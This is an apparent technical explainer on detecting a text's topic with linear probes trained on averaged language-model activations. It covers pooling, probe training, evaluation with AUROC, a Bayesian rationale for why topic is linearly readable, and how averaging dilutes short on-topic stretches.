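# Detecting the topic of a text with linear probes on averaged language-model activations

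## The method and the terms it needs

A linear probe detects a passage's topic from the numbers a language model computes while processing it, rather than from the passage's words or the model's written answer. The model turns each piece of the passage into a long list of numbers. A program averages these lists, and a simple classifier trained on labelled passages turns the average into a score. The method takes little compute because the language model stays unchanged.

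The method can also be accurate. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used linear probes on four language models to identify sentences about environmental, social and governance matters in company reports and news articles. The probes outscored the models' own yes-or-no answers in all twelve comparisons, and the best probes came within 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points of classifiers that other researchers had trained for this task. These probes combined scores from nearly every layer of the model, so they were more elaborate than the basic method described below, which uses a single layer.

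### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, punctuation marks and fragments of longer words. The model then looks up a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This layer-0 vector depends only on the token, so "discharge" has the same layer-0 vector in a hospital note and in a manual for car batteries. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for concepts such as ambition and envy on several open models, including Llama-3-8B, in which each token's vector has 4,096 numbers.

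Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, which add context to each token's vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this arrangement as a residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, and each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. The running vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the layer-0 vector and the outputs of all layers so far. A token's activation at a given layer is its running vector just after that layer.

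Attention in these models works in only one direction, so a token's activation can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. If a passage opens with the word "Discharge" and the next sentence mentions a hospital, that mention does not affect the activation for "Discharge" at any layer. If the same word appears near the end of the passage, its activation can use information from everything before it.

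### The procedure on one example

Suppose a researcher wants to find the passages about medicine in a large collection of text. She gathers 700 passages about medicine (the positives) and 700 about other things (the negatives), each 300 to 500 tokens long, and sets aside another 300 of each for testing. These sizes come from *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark for comparing ways of turning many token vectors into one. Its 17 concepts mostly concern register, tone and syntax, so its scores are a poor guide to how well these methods detect topics, but its design can still be used for them.

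She runs every passage through the model and records the activation of each token at one chosen layer, *l*. A passage of 400 tokens gives 400 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 1.6 million numbers in all. Mean pooling reduces these to a single vector by averaging them position by position:

h = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

The passage vector h is the average of the activations aᵢ over the passage's n tokens, where aᵢ is the activation of token i at layer *l*. It has 4,096 numbers regardless of the passage's length. Other pooling rules exist, such as keeping only the last token's activation.

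The training data now form a table with 1,400 rows, one for each passage, and 4,096 columns, together with a label for each row. The probe has one weight for each column and one further number, the bias b. Its score for a passage is

s = w · h + b

where w · h means multiplying each number in the passage vector by its weight and adding up the 4,096 products. A sigmoid function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

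p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of s = 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe marks a passage as medical whenever s is positive.

Training the probe means finding w and b. Logistic regression, a common choice, adjusts them step by step so that p moves towards 1 for the medical passages and towards 0 for the others. A quicker way to get w is to subtract the average of the 700 other passage vectors from the average of the 700 medical ones. This is called the difference of means. Either way, w is a list of 4,096 numbers, like each passage vector, so one can picture it as a direction in the same space, called the probe direction. With b fixed, a passage scores higher the further its vector lies along this direction.

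### Where the method comes from

The name "probe" for such a classifier goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who worked on image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer without letting the classifiers influence the network. Their formula, softmax(Wh + b), handles any number of classes and reduces to the sigmoid above when there are two. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that the labels need not be the ones the network learned to predict, so researchers can test any layer for information about any factor they have labels for, such as the topic of a text.

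Work on language had started slightly earlier. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, a document classifier that gives every word a vector, averages the vectors in a document and feeds the average to a linear classifier. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by subject, a version that also used word pairs reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a deep convolutional network. It took one second per pass through the training data, while the deep network took at least 24 minutes. FastText learns its word vectors for each task, and a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Topic probes keep the average and the linear classifier but replace the word vectors with activations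 from a large pretrained model. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses this method on Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate probe at every layer.

### What counts as a topic

A probe can pick up anything that separates the 700 positives from the 700 negatives, so the labels have to follow a rule about topic and nothing else. The topic of a passage is what it is about. Librarians have long had to separate topic from genre, which is the kind of work something is. The Library of Congress (2014) keeps genre terms, such as "dictionaries" and "yearbooks", in a separate list from its subject headings. *Organize the Web* (2025) similarly sorts web pages into 24 topic categories and, separately, 24 format categories, where format includes style, intent and venue. Topic and genre vary independently. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and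 Generated Text Detection* (2024) gives the example of a customer's comments on a jazz album, where the genre is review and the topic is entertainment. Other reviews are about science or history.

Genre complicates labeling for the medicine probe. A novel set in a hospital may be full of wards and nurses, but a page on which two surgeons argue about their divorce is not about medicine. A page that follows an operation step by step may well be, so each passage needs its own label rather than one for the whole book.

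A text's topic can differ from what its source, tone or intent suggests. A drug company's earnings report comes from the pharmaceutical industry and names medicines on nearly every page, but its topic is revenue. If a mechanic describes a failing gearbox as a patient with "presenting symptoms", the tone is clinical but the topic is still cars. A cancer charity's letter may be intended only to raise money, yet if most of it explains how a leukaemia treatment works, its topic is medicine.

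Keywords are not enough to decide such cases. Hazenoot and colleagues found some of their sentences by keyword search, and a sentence containing "green" could be about a traffic light. Three expert annotators therefore labelled every sentence using a shared rubric. A rubric for medicine might require that disease, diagnosis or the treatment of patients be the main subject of the passage. People will still disagree about some pages, such as the part of the earnings report that describes a clinical trial, and the probe can be no more precise than the rule used to assign its labels.

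A confound is a property that correlates with the label in the data but isn't the topic. If all 700 medical passages came from journals and all 700 others from newspapers, a probe that responded only to journal prose would score as well as one that responded to medicine.

### Held-out passages, accuracy and AUROC

A high score on the training passages means very little. The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 1,400 passages to fit, so some setting of those numbers will almost always sort the training set perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The score that matters is the one on the held-out passages, the 300 medical and 300 other ones not used in the fitting. These shouldn't be used to choose the layer either, so researchers often keep a third portion of the data for such choices. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their examples for training,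 10% for these choices (the validation set) and 20% for the final test.

Accuracy is the share of held-out passages that fall on the correct side of the cut-off. It depends on where the cut-off is and how common the topic is. In a collection where one passage in a hundred is medical, a classifier that marks nothing as medical is 99% accurate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive passage scores above a randomly chosen negative one:

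AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻)

The example has 300 × 300 = 90,000 possible pairs of one medical and one non-medical held-out passage. An AUROC of 0.95 means the medical passage scores higher in 85,500 of them. A probe that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Two models can have similar AUROCs but noticeably different accuracies. When Hazenoot and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it directly whether sentences concerned the environment, the models' answers had AUROCs of 0.969 and 0.973 but accuracies of 0.864 and 0.930. The most likely explanation is that Llama's answers ranked the sentences almost as well as Gemma's, but the cut-off was in a worse place.

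Neither measure corrects for a narrow test set. Held-out passages usually come from the same collection as the training passages and share its peculiarities. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that their test accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of text, because a single language model generated all their examples from a single prompt.

### Two claims that a high score may support

If the medicine probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out passages, a reader might conclude that the topic can be predicted from the activations, or that the model represents the concept of medicine and uses it to produce its output. These two claims need different evidence.

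The held-out score is the right kind of evidence for the claim about prediction, but it is not enough on its own. If a classifier trained only on word counts does equally well, the activations have added nothing. A control task, such as training the same probe on shuffled labels, helps to show how much of the score could come from memorising. Testing the probe on passages from new sources checks whether the result depends on one collection. A user who only wants to sort documents needs only the claim about prediction to hold.

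The claim that a model represents and uses a property is about the model itself, and the probe is not part of the model. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to training the two separately. The model learns its task first, and the probe is then trained on the model's activations, so the probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that the probe may be detecting a feature that merely accompanies the property of interest.

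How much this matters depends partly on what "represents" means. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's proposal that a pattern of activations represents a feature only if, among other conditions, the system uses the information in that pattern to perform its task. By that standard, activations don't represent a topic just because a researcher can read the topic from them.

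Showing that a model uses information requires intervention, which means changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a probe for true and false statements. It split the probe direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of simpler parts, and then removed chosen features from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So some of what this probe relied on had little to do with the model's answers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, where a linear method could often recover a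 word's category, but the directions it found had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

Truth and word categories are not topics, so a medicine probe might do better. One could test this by adding the probe direction to the activations while the model continues a passage and checking whether the continuation turns towards medicine. Agarwal ran similar tests on the concepts in *PoolBench* and found that, for most of them, directions that detected the concept well were much less effective at making the model produce more of it.

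## Why topic can be read from a language model's activations

Language models are trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, not to sort passages by topic. A topic probe can still work for two reasons. The model may compute the topic because it helps predict the next token, or the activations may simply preserve which words occurred, and the probe learns which words indicate each topic. Both are probably true to some degree, and much of the research on this question tries to separate them.

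### Predicting the next word

Suppose a passage breaks off after "They were worried about the rising". The next word might be "temperature" in an article about a hospital ward, but is more likely to be "prices" in one about the economy. Only the text before those six words can indicate which is more likely. A model therefore predicts better if it carries information about the topic forward than if it uses only the last few words, and training favours better prediction.

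Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, looked for this link in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained probes to identify the topic of newsgroup posts from the activations of single tokens, then compared the probes' success with GPT-2's prediction error on 701,243 tokens. After adjusting for each token's position and for differences between posts, the error was 0.15 lower where the probe identified the topic correctly, against a baseline of 4.65. The effect is small, and the correlation doesn't establish that information about the topic caused the better predictions.

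### Topic models and de Finetti's theorem

A precise version of the argument needs a mathematical definition of a topic. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in the early 2000s, treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A medical topic gives "patient" a higher probability than a financial one does. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) describes how LDA generates a document. LDA first draws a topic mixture θ for the document, such as 70% medicine and 30% finance. For each position in the document, it then picks a topic according to θ and a word according to that topic's probabilities.

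Fitting LDA to real documents produces recognisable topics, even though people don't write the way LDA assumes. In Wikipedia articles, Zhang and colleagues found one topic whose top words included "storm", "hurricane" and "winds", and another with "song", "album" and "band".

Word order makes no difference in LDA. A sequence is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its probability unchanged, and de Finetti's theorem describes all such sequences, provided they could go on indefinitely. They behave as if someone had first drawn a hidden θ and then drawn every word independently, given θ:

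p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(θ) p(x₁ | θ) … p(xₙ | θ) dθ

Dividing this formula for n + 1 words by the same formula for n words, and applying Bayes' rule, gives the probability of the next word:

p(next word | text) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | text) dθ

The posterior, p(θ | text), is the probability of each θ given the text so far. The formula averages the predictions under each θ, weighted by the posterior. A perfect next-word predictor for exchangeable text must therefore give the same probabilities as calculating the posterior over topics and predicting from it.

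Real text is not exchangeable, since word order affects how probable a text is. The word "pressure" is far more likely straight after "blood" than three sentences later. Zhang and colleagues argue that the formula may still hold approximately for topic, because topic depends little on word order. For example, a reader can tell that a shuffled page from a medical textbook is about medicine.

The formula also assumes that θ stays the same throughout the text, but writers change the subject. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) allows for this with a "discourse vector", which represents what the text is about and changes slowly from word to word. These changes should matter less in a passage of 400 tokens than in a whole book.

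Language models also depart from the formula on data that really are exchangeable. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models on artificial sequences and found clear deviations from Bayesian prediction, especially over long stretches. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that the match cannot be exact, because reordering an unordered set of examples can change a model's predictions, but argues that the predictions can stay close to the Bayesian ones on average. An approximate match may be enough for a topic probe, which only has to score passages on the topic higher than other passages.

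### From predictions to activations

De Finetti's theorem concerns the probabilities a model produces, not its activations. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) connects the two. A model computes its next-token prediction from the final activation of the latest token, so this vector must contain all the information from the text that the prediction depends on. If the text is exchangeable and the model predicts perfectly, the vector also determines the posterior over θ.

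They tested the idea on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of points drawn from one of 784 possible rectangles. A linear probe on the last activation identified the rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. In another, the sequences were random numbers, and the average of the first ten could be read from the activation at the tenth. The tenth number could also be read from it, but the other nine only roughly, so the model had kept a summary of the sequence and discarded most of the detail.

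A vector can hold information in a form that no linear probe can read. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a reason to expect a linear form. They assume that hidden concepts, which could include topics, generate the text. The model's log-probability for a token depends on the product of its final activation with a fixed vector for that token. The true log-probability depends on the posterior over concepts. Setting the two equal for many tokens and solving for the activation gives

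f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

where f(x) is the final activation after text x, log p(c | x) lists the log posterior probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts, and A and b are fixed. The log-odds between two topics is a difference of log-probabilities, so a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation can recover it.

The theorem assumes that the model predicts perfectly, that its token vectors are sufficiently varied, and that the text almost determines which concepts produced it. It also sets conditions on how much single tokens shift the posterior. It describes the last layer at one position, while topic probes often use averages from a middle layer. Liu and colleagues tested its consequences on Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, using pairs of texts that differ in one of 27 binary concepts. The probe directions matched the predicted ones, but the experiments did not test topic.

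### Why an average suits topic

Averaging works for a reason that doesn't require the model to have inferred anything. Suppose every passage is entirely about medicine (M) or entirely about finance (F), and its words are independent once the topic is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(M | text) / P(F | text)] = log [P(M) / P(F)] + Σ nᵥ log [p(v | M) / p(v | F)]

where the sum runs over the words v in the vocabulary and nᵥ is the number of times v occurs. Each occurrence adds a fixed amount, so the log-odds is a weighted sum of word counts, which is exactly what a linear classifier computes.

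For example, suppose "patient" has probability 0.004 in medical text and 0.001 in financial text, while "market" has probability 0.0005 in medical text and 0.002 in financial text. Each "patient" multiplies the odds of medicine by 4, and each "market" divides them by 4. If the two topics start out equally likely, a passage with three occurrences of "patient" and one of "market" has odds of 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 16 to 1, in favour of medicine. The natural logarithm of 16 is about 2.77, and applying the sigmoid to it gives a probability of 0.94 that the passage is medical.

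Suppose that each word has one fixed vector, and that its dot product with the probe direction w is the word's log ratio. The passage vector h is the average of the word vectors, so w · h is the average of the log ratios. For the four words above, it is 2.77 / 4 = 0.69.

Dividing by length discards the amount of evidence. Twelve occurrences of "patient" and four of "market" also average 0.69, so a linear probe on the average must give this passage the same score as the four-word one, even though the odds are now 65,536 to 1. If the topics are equally common, this affects only the probe's confidence, since the average and the sum have the same sign. If one topic is rare, it can change the answer. When only one passage in a hundred is medical, the four-word passage is probably not medical (odds of about 1 to 6), while the sixteen-word passage almost certainly is (about 660 to 1).

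In practice the loss is often smaller. The passages in the medicine example are all 300 to 500 tokens long, so their lengths differ by less than a factor of two. The sum also exaggerates the evidence in real text, because related words occur together and the formula counts "blood" and "pressure" as independent clues. And if a later layer's activations already carry the running log-odds described by Liu and colleagues, their average will still tend to grow with passage length.

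Passages of this length usually contain more than enough evidence to identify the topic. Cagnetta and Christensen (*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, 2026) analysed a model in which each document has one topic and its words are drawn independently. The posterior again depends only on the word counts, and the probability it gives to a wrong topic falls exponentially with length. The length needed to single out one topic among D grows as log D, so going from 100 topics to 10,000 doubles it.

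One difficulty remains. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 4,096 numbers in each vector, so there may be no direction that matches every word's log ratio. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, shows that an average can reveal the topic anyway. If documents are mixtures of topics, as in LDA, the expected average of a document's word vectors is

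μ = θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θ_K c_K

where θₖ is topic k's share of the document and cₖ is the average vector of words drawn from that topic. With two topics, a document that is 70% medicine lies, on average, 70% of the way along the line from the finance point to the medicine point. The difference of means estimates the direction of that line.

The formula holds for any word vectors, even random ones, but the choice of vectors affects how far a real passage strays from its expected position. With random vectors, "patient" and "nurse" pull the average in unrelated directions, so the position of a short passage depends on which word the writer happened to use. Freyaldenhoven proves that when vectors are fitted exactly to how often words occur together, words that favour the same topics to the same degree have identical vectors. Swapping one such word for another would then leave the average unchanged.

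Common words such as "the" provide almost no evidence about topic but still count towards the average. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) therefore uses a weighted average that gives these words less influence, and reports better results with it on tasks involving word meanings.

### Testing the argument on trained models

*Deep de Finetti* was an early attempt to test the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues began with artificial documents, for which the theorem's assumptions hold exactly. Each document had 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 according to a mixture of five topics. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next word in 10,000 of these documents, then fitted a linear probe to recover the topic mixtures of new ones. The probe identified the largest topic correctly 82.8% of the time when one topic tended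 to dominate and 70.5% when the mixtures were most even. LDA, whose assumptions match how these documents were generated, reached 87% and 79.6%.

A much simpler system also beat the transformer. Like fastText, it learned one vector per word jointly with the classifier. It scored 85.8% on the easiest documents and 79.4% on the hardest. The comparison favours this system, because it learned its vectors from the topic labels, while the transformer was trained without them. Context also adds no information in documents whose words are drawn independently. Still, the result raised the possibility that the transformer merely gave each word a distinct vector and the probe learned how those vectors relate to topics.

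To test whether the transformers did more than tell words apart, Zhang and colleagues made five datasets, each from a different set of topics, and trained one transformer on each. They then fitted probes for all 25 combinations of transformer and dataset. Each transformer gave good results only on the dataset it was trained on. A transformer that only told words apart should have worked about equally well on all five, so training had shaped each one's activations around its particular topics. The contrast was weaker for a small version of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. One possible reason is that the BERT probes used averages over all tokens, which preserve more about individual words, while the other probes used only the last token.

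For natural text, they used Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 and about 18,000 online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups. They fitted LDA to each collection with 20 topics and again with 100, then trained probes on averaged last-layer activations to predict LDA's topic mixture for each document. The table shows how often the probe and LDA agreed on a document's largest topic. The untrained GPT-2 has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights.

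| Model | 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 20 Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| BERT | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |
| Random guessing | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

The untrained GPT-2 did far better than guessing. Freyaldenhoven's result suggests this is because random weights still give each word its own vector, and an average of such vectors carries information about the topic. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searched individual dimensions of newer models for interpretable features, found a similar effect. Untrained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions and 0.5 for chance. The paper attributes the untrained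 models' scores to similarities between token vectors that persist through the random layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this reason that researchers should compare a probe's score with that of a probe on an untrained model of the same architecture. On WikiText-103 with 20 topics, a probe on trained GPT-2 scored 81.7 percentage points above random guessing, but only 28.6 points above a probe on the untrained model. With 100 topics, it scored 41 points above the untrained model. These gains don't show that the trained model's activations are better than plain word counts, because the untrained model's random layers scramble some of the information in the words.

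Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The WikiText-103 scores come from only 60 test documents, so each document counts for 1.7 points, and the gap between GPT-2 and BERT with 20 topics is about one document. The 20 Newsgroups scores come from 7,532 posts, so the advantage of GPT-2 and Llama 2 over BERT is more convincing there. Llama 2 has over 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but scored only about a point higher.

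The labels also limit what we can conclude from the scores, because they came from LDA rather than from people judging what each document was about. Agreement of 61% on 20 Newsgroups could reflect a weak probe, poor LDA labels or both. LDA uses only word counts, so a model gets no credit for recognising a topic that the counts miss. LDA's topics also needn't be topics in the ordinary sense. For example, Zhang and colleagues labelled one "Biography", which is arguably a genre.

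### Topic structure in the layer-0 vectors

The five-by-five control shows that training shaped the activations around topics, but not where in the network this happened, which could have been before the first layer. Li, Li and Risteski (2023) prove in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* that training can put topic structure into the layer-0 vectors alone. They study a one-layer transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Its attention is fixed and uniform, so it predicts each missing word from a plain average of the document's vectors, and training can change only the layer-0 vectors. In the best solution, the dot product of two words' vectors is larger on average when the words belong to the same topic, because this lets words in the document raise the predicted probability of others from their topic.

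The proof assumes infinitely long documents and topics that share no words. The second assumption excludes words like "discharge", which belong to more than one topic. Li and colleagues also studied the opposite case, with fixed word vectors and trainable attention, and found that attention can learn the topic structure instead.

Pretrained models represent words from the same topic with more similar vectors, as predicted, but to very different degrees. Li and colleagues took topics from an LDA model of Wikipedia and kept only words that clearly belonged to one topic. In BERT, the layer-0 vectors of words from the same topic were on average 1.21 times as similar as those of words from different topics. The ratio was 6.44 in RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, and 1.00 in an untrained BERT. A probe on averaged activations may therefore benefit from what the model learned about individual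 words, even if the later layers add little.

### How far the argument reaches

A good predictor doesn't always have to infer the topic. Cagnetta and Christensen compare two ways of predicting words in their artificial documents. One uses stored knowledge of the topics in the training data. The other ignores the topics and estimates each word's probability from how often it has already appeared in the document. A trained one-layer transformer matched the first method when there were 32 topics and the second when there were 8,192.

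Their theory predicts that the transformer switches to stored topics once the number of training tokens exceeds the number of topics times the vocabulary size. Before that point, a topic probe could still succeed, because the log-odds is a weighted sum of word counts and the transformer has to track those counts. The probe would then learn which words go with which topic from its training labels.

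*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as an open question whether models of natural language lay out their posteriors over abstract hidden variables, such as the type of discourse, in the orderly way that small transformers do on artificial data. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested a case between artificial data and natural language. He had a Gemma model write ordinary text while a program pushed its activations along one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on the small transformer's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. So a model can learn a hidden variable from realistic text in a form that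 a linear probe can read, though these directions changed much faster than the topic of a typical passage.

Language models may not encode every kind of inference linearly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long series of random numbers and found that the activations encoding the inferred distribution lay along curved surfaces, which a single direction may describe poorly. Detecting a topic is easier than recovering a whole distribution, because the probe only has to find a direction along which passages about, for example, medicine tend to score higher than other passages.

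## Averaging over tokens

Mean pooling steadies the probe's score because each token has only a small effect on the average. For the same reason, it can hide a short stretch about medicine in a passage about something else.

### Token scores

A linear probe gives the same result whether it scores the average of the activations or averages the scores of the individual tokens:

w · h + b = [(w · a₁ + b) + (w · a₂ + b) + … + (w · aₙ + b)] / n

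The two sides are equal because the score is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the four tokens of a passage score 3, −1, 2 and 0, the passage scores 1, and the first token contributes 0.75 to that score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mean pooling as scoring every token and then averaging, and uses the token scores to draw heatmaps of a text. If the medicine probe marks a drug company's earnings report as medical, a heatmap can show whether the high scores come from one paragraph about a clinical trial or from the whole page.

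A heatmap can highlight tokens that aren't themselves evidence of the topic, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. For example, the word "the" may score highly because "chemotherapy" came just before it. Token scores are also harder to interpret than passage scores, because the probe was trained on averages and single activations vary far more. A token with a score of 3 is therefore weaker evidence of the topic than a passage with a score of 3.

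The identity fails if the sigmoid comes before the averaging. Suppose one token scores 10 and nine others score −1. Their average is 0.1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.52, so the probe marks the passage as medical. Applying the sigmoid to each token first gives about 1 for the first token and 0.27 for each of the others. These average 0.34, so the probe no longer marks the passage as medical, because the sigmoid limits how much any one token can contribute.

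Dividing each activation by its norm (its length as a vector) before averaging also changes the result, because tokens with large activations then count for less. One can still display each token's contribution, but the contributions add up to a different score. The identity still holds after adjustments that are the same for every token, such as subtracting a fixed number from each of the 4,096 columns and dividing by another.

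### Noise and dilution

Averaging helps because individual tokens are unreliable. In a page about surgery, "incision" might score highly and "Tuesday" might not. Suppose tokens from on-topic passages score 2 on average, tokens from off-topic passages score 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A random on-topic token then outscores a random off-topic one 92% of the time. If the tokens are independent, the average over 400 of them has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05. A threshold of 1, halfway between the two means, is then 20 standard deviations from each, so the probe makes practically no mistakes.

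Suppose a 400-token passage has only 20 on-topic tokens, perhaps a sentence about a heart operation in a politician's biography. The average is (20 × 2 + 380 × 0) / 400 = 0.1, so a threshold of 1 misses almost every such passage. A threshold of 0.05 would catch 84% of them, but it would also flag 16% of passages with no on-topic tokens.

Real tokens are not independent, because neighbouring activations draw on much of the same context. If the average correlation between the scores of two tokens is r, the average over n tokens is only as steady as an average over

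n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.038 reduces 400 tokens to 25 effective tokens, and the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.05 to 0.2. This hardly matters for passages that are wholly on or off topic, which are still five standard deviations from the threshold. It matters a great deal for the biography. A threshold of 0.05 now catches 60% of such passages and marks 40% of the off-topic ones.

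Max pooling keeps only the highest token score, so off-topic tokens can't lower the passage's score. But the highest of 400 token scores is high by chance even in an off-topic passage. In the example, the maximum averages about 3.0 for an off-topic passage and about 3.9 for a passage with 20 on-topic tokens.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise between the two, which averages the scores in every window of a fixed length and keeps the highest average. If the 20 on-topic tokens are consecutive and the window is 20 tokens long, one window averages about 2, while the highest-scoring window in an off-topic passage averages about 0.5, so the original threshold of 1 works again.

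| Pooling rule | Off-topic passage | Passage with 20 on-topic tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, independent tokens | 0 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Mean, 25 effective tokens | 0 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Maximum, independent tokens | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| Best 20-token window, independent tokens | about 0.5 | about 2 | over 0.99 |

When tokens are independent, the maximum ranks passages barely better than the mean. Its advantage is larger when a slight shared shift, up or down, correlates the token scores within a passage. A correlation of 0.038 corresponds to a shift with a standard deviation of 0.19, which is large compared with a difference of 0.1 between means but small compared with a difference of 0.9 between maxima. With this shift, the AUROC of the maximum falls only to about 0.92.

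The maximum also depends on passage length. If tokens are independent and the threshold is 3.5, about 9% of 400-token off-topic passages exceed it, and about 60% of 4,000-token ones do. Max pooling therefore requires passages of similar length or a threshold that rises with length. The window rule is much less affected by length here, because long runs of off-topic tokens rarely score highly by chance.

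Some researchers use "max pooling" for a different operation, which takes the largest value across tokens in each of the 4,096 dimensions before applying the probe. The resulting vector mixes values from many tokens and may not resemble any of their activations.

### Short examples and long stories

Abdelwahab and colleagues found that averaging worked well on short texts but failed on long ones. They trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, which are closer to themes than to topics, and tried to make their positive and negative examples differ only in whether the concept was present. They took one to three consecutive sentences from a Project Gutenberg book as a template, and GPT-4o wrote two new texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. They then checked the labels with a separate prompt and kept only pairs whose two labels differed.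 In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The datasets ranged from 8,296 examples (investigation) to 15,350 (envy).

In one study, researchers trained two kinds of probe at every layer of seven models, one on the activation averaged over tokens and one on the last token's activation. For the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B, the probes trained on averages were more accurate at most layers, though the gap narrowed towards the end of the network. Results were similar for the other models and concepts.

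The gap between the averaged vectors and the last token's vector was largest at layer 0, where the average gave 87% accuracy and the last token gave close to 50%. The last token's low accuracy is unsurprising, since its layer-0 vector identifies only that token, which is usually a full stop or a quotation mark. The probe on the average reached 87% although it could use only which tokens occurred. A probe on the last token's activation reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

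The matched templates therefore left clues in the vocabulary. They fix sentence structure, but a text about ambition still tends to contain words like "aim" and "million". Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran controls with random input tokens and with shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50% in both. These results are evidence that the probe didn't merely memorise its training examples, but they can't show that it relied on context rather than vocabulary, because random tokens destroy both.

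The long texts were 50 stories for each concept, written by a language model. Each story had three paragraphs of ten sentences, joined by two transition sentences, and the concept appeared only in the transitions. After every word, one probe used the activation of the latest token, and the other used the average of all activations up to that point.

At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the output of the latest-token probe, averaged over the stories, rose above 0.5 in the transition sentences and fell below 0.5 afterwards. The running average did not show this pattern. If all sentences are equally long, transition sentences make up one eleventh of the text read so far at the end of each of the two transitions. The other ten elevenths pull the average towards the level of ordinary narrative.

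Abdelwahab and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the model's inference of a concept goes beyond a bag of words (the words in a text without their order). Dilution explains the failure more simply, because the running average at layer 13 failed even though the activations it averaged included context. Abdelwahab and colleagues did not test an average over only the latest sentence, which might have succeeded. For topic detection, the stories are a reason to split long documents into passages short enough to have one subject each.

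### The first token

Some tokens distort an average because their activations are far larger than the rest. The first token usually distorts it most. Many models start every text with the same special start token. Attention can't use later tokens, so the start token's activation at any given layer is the same for every passage.

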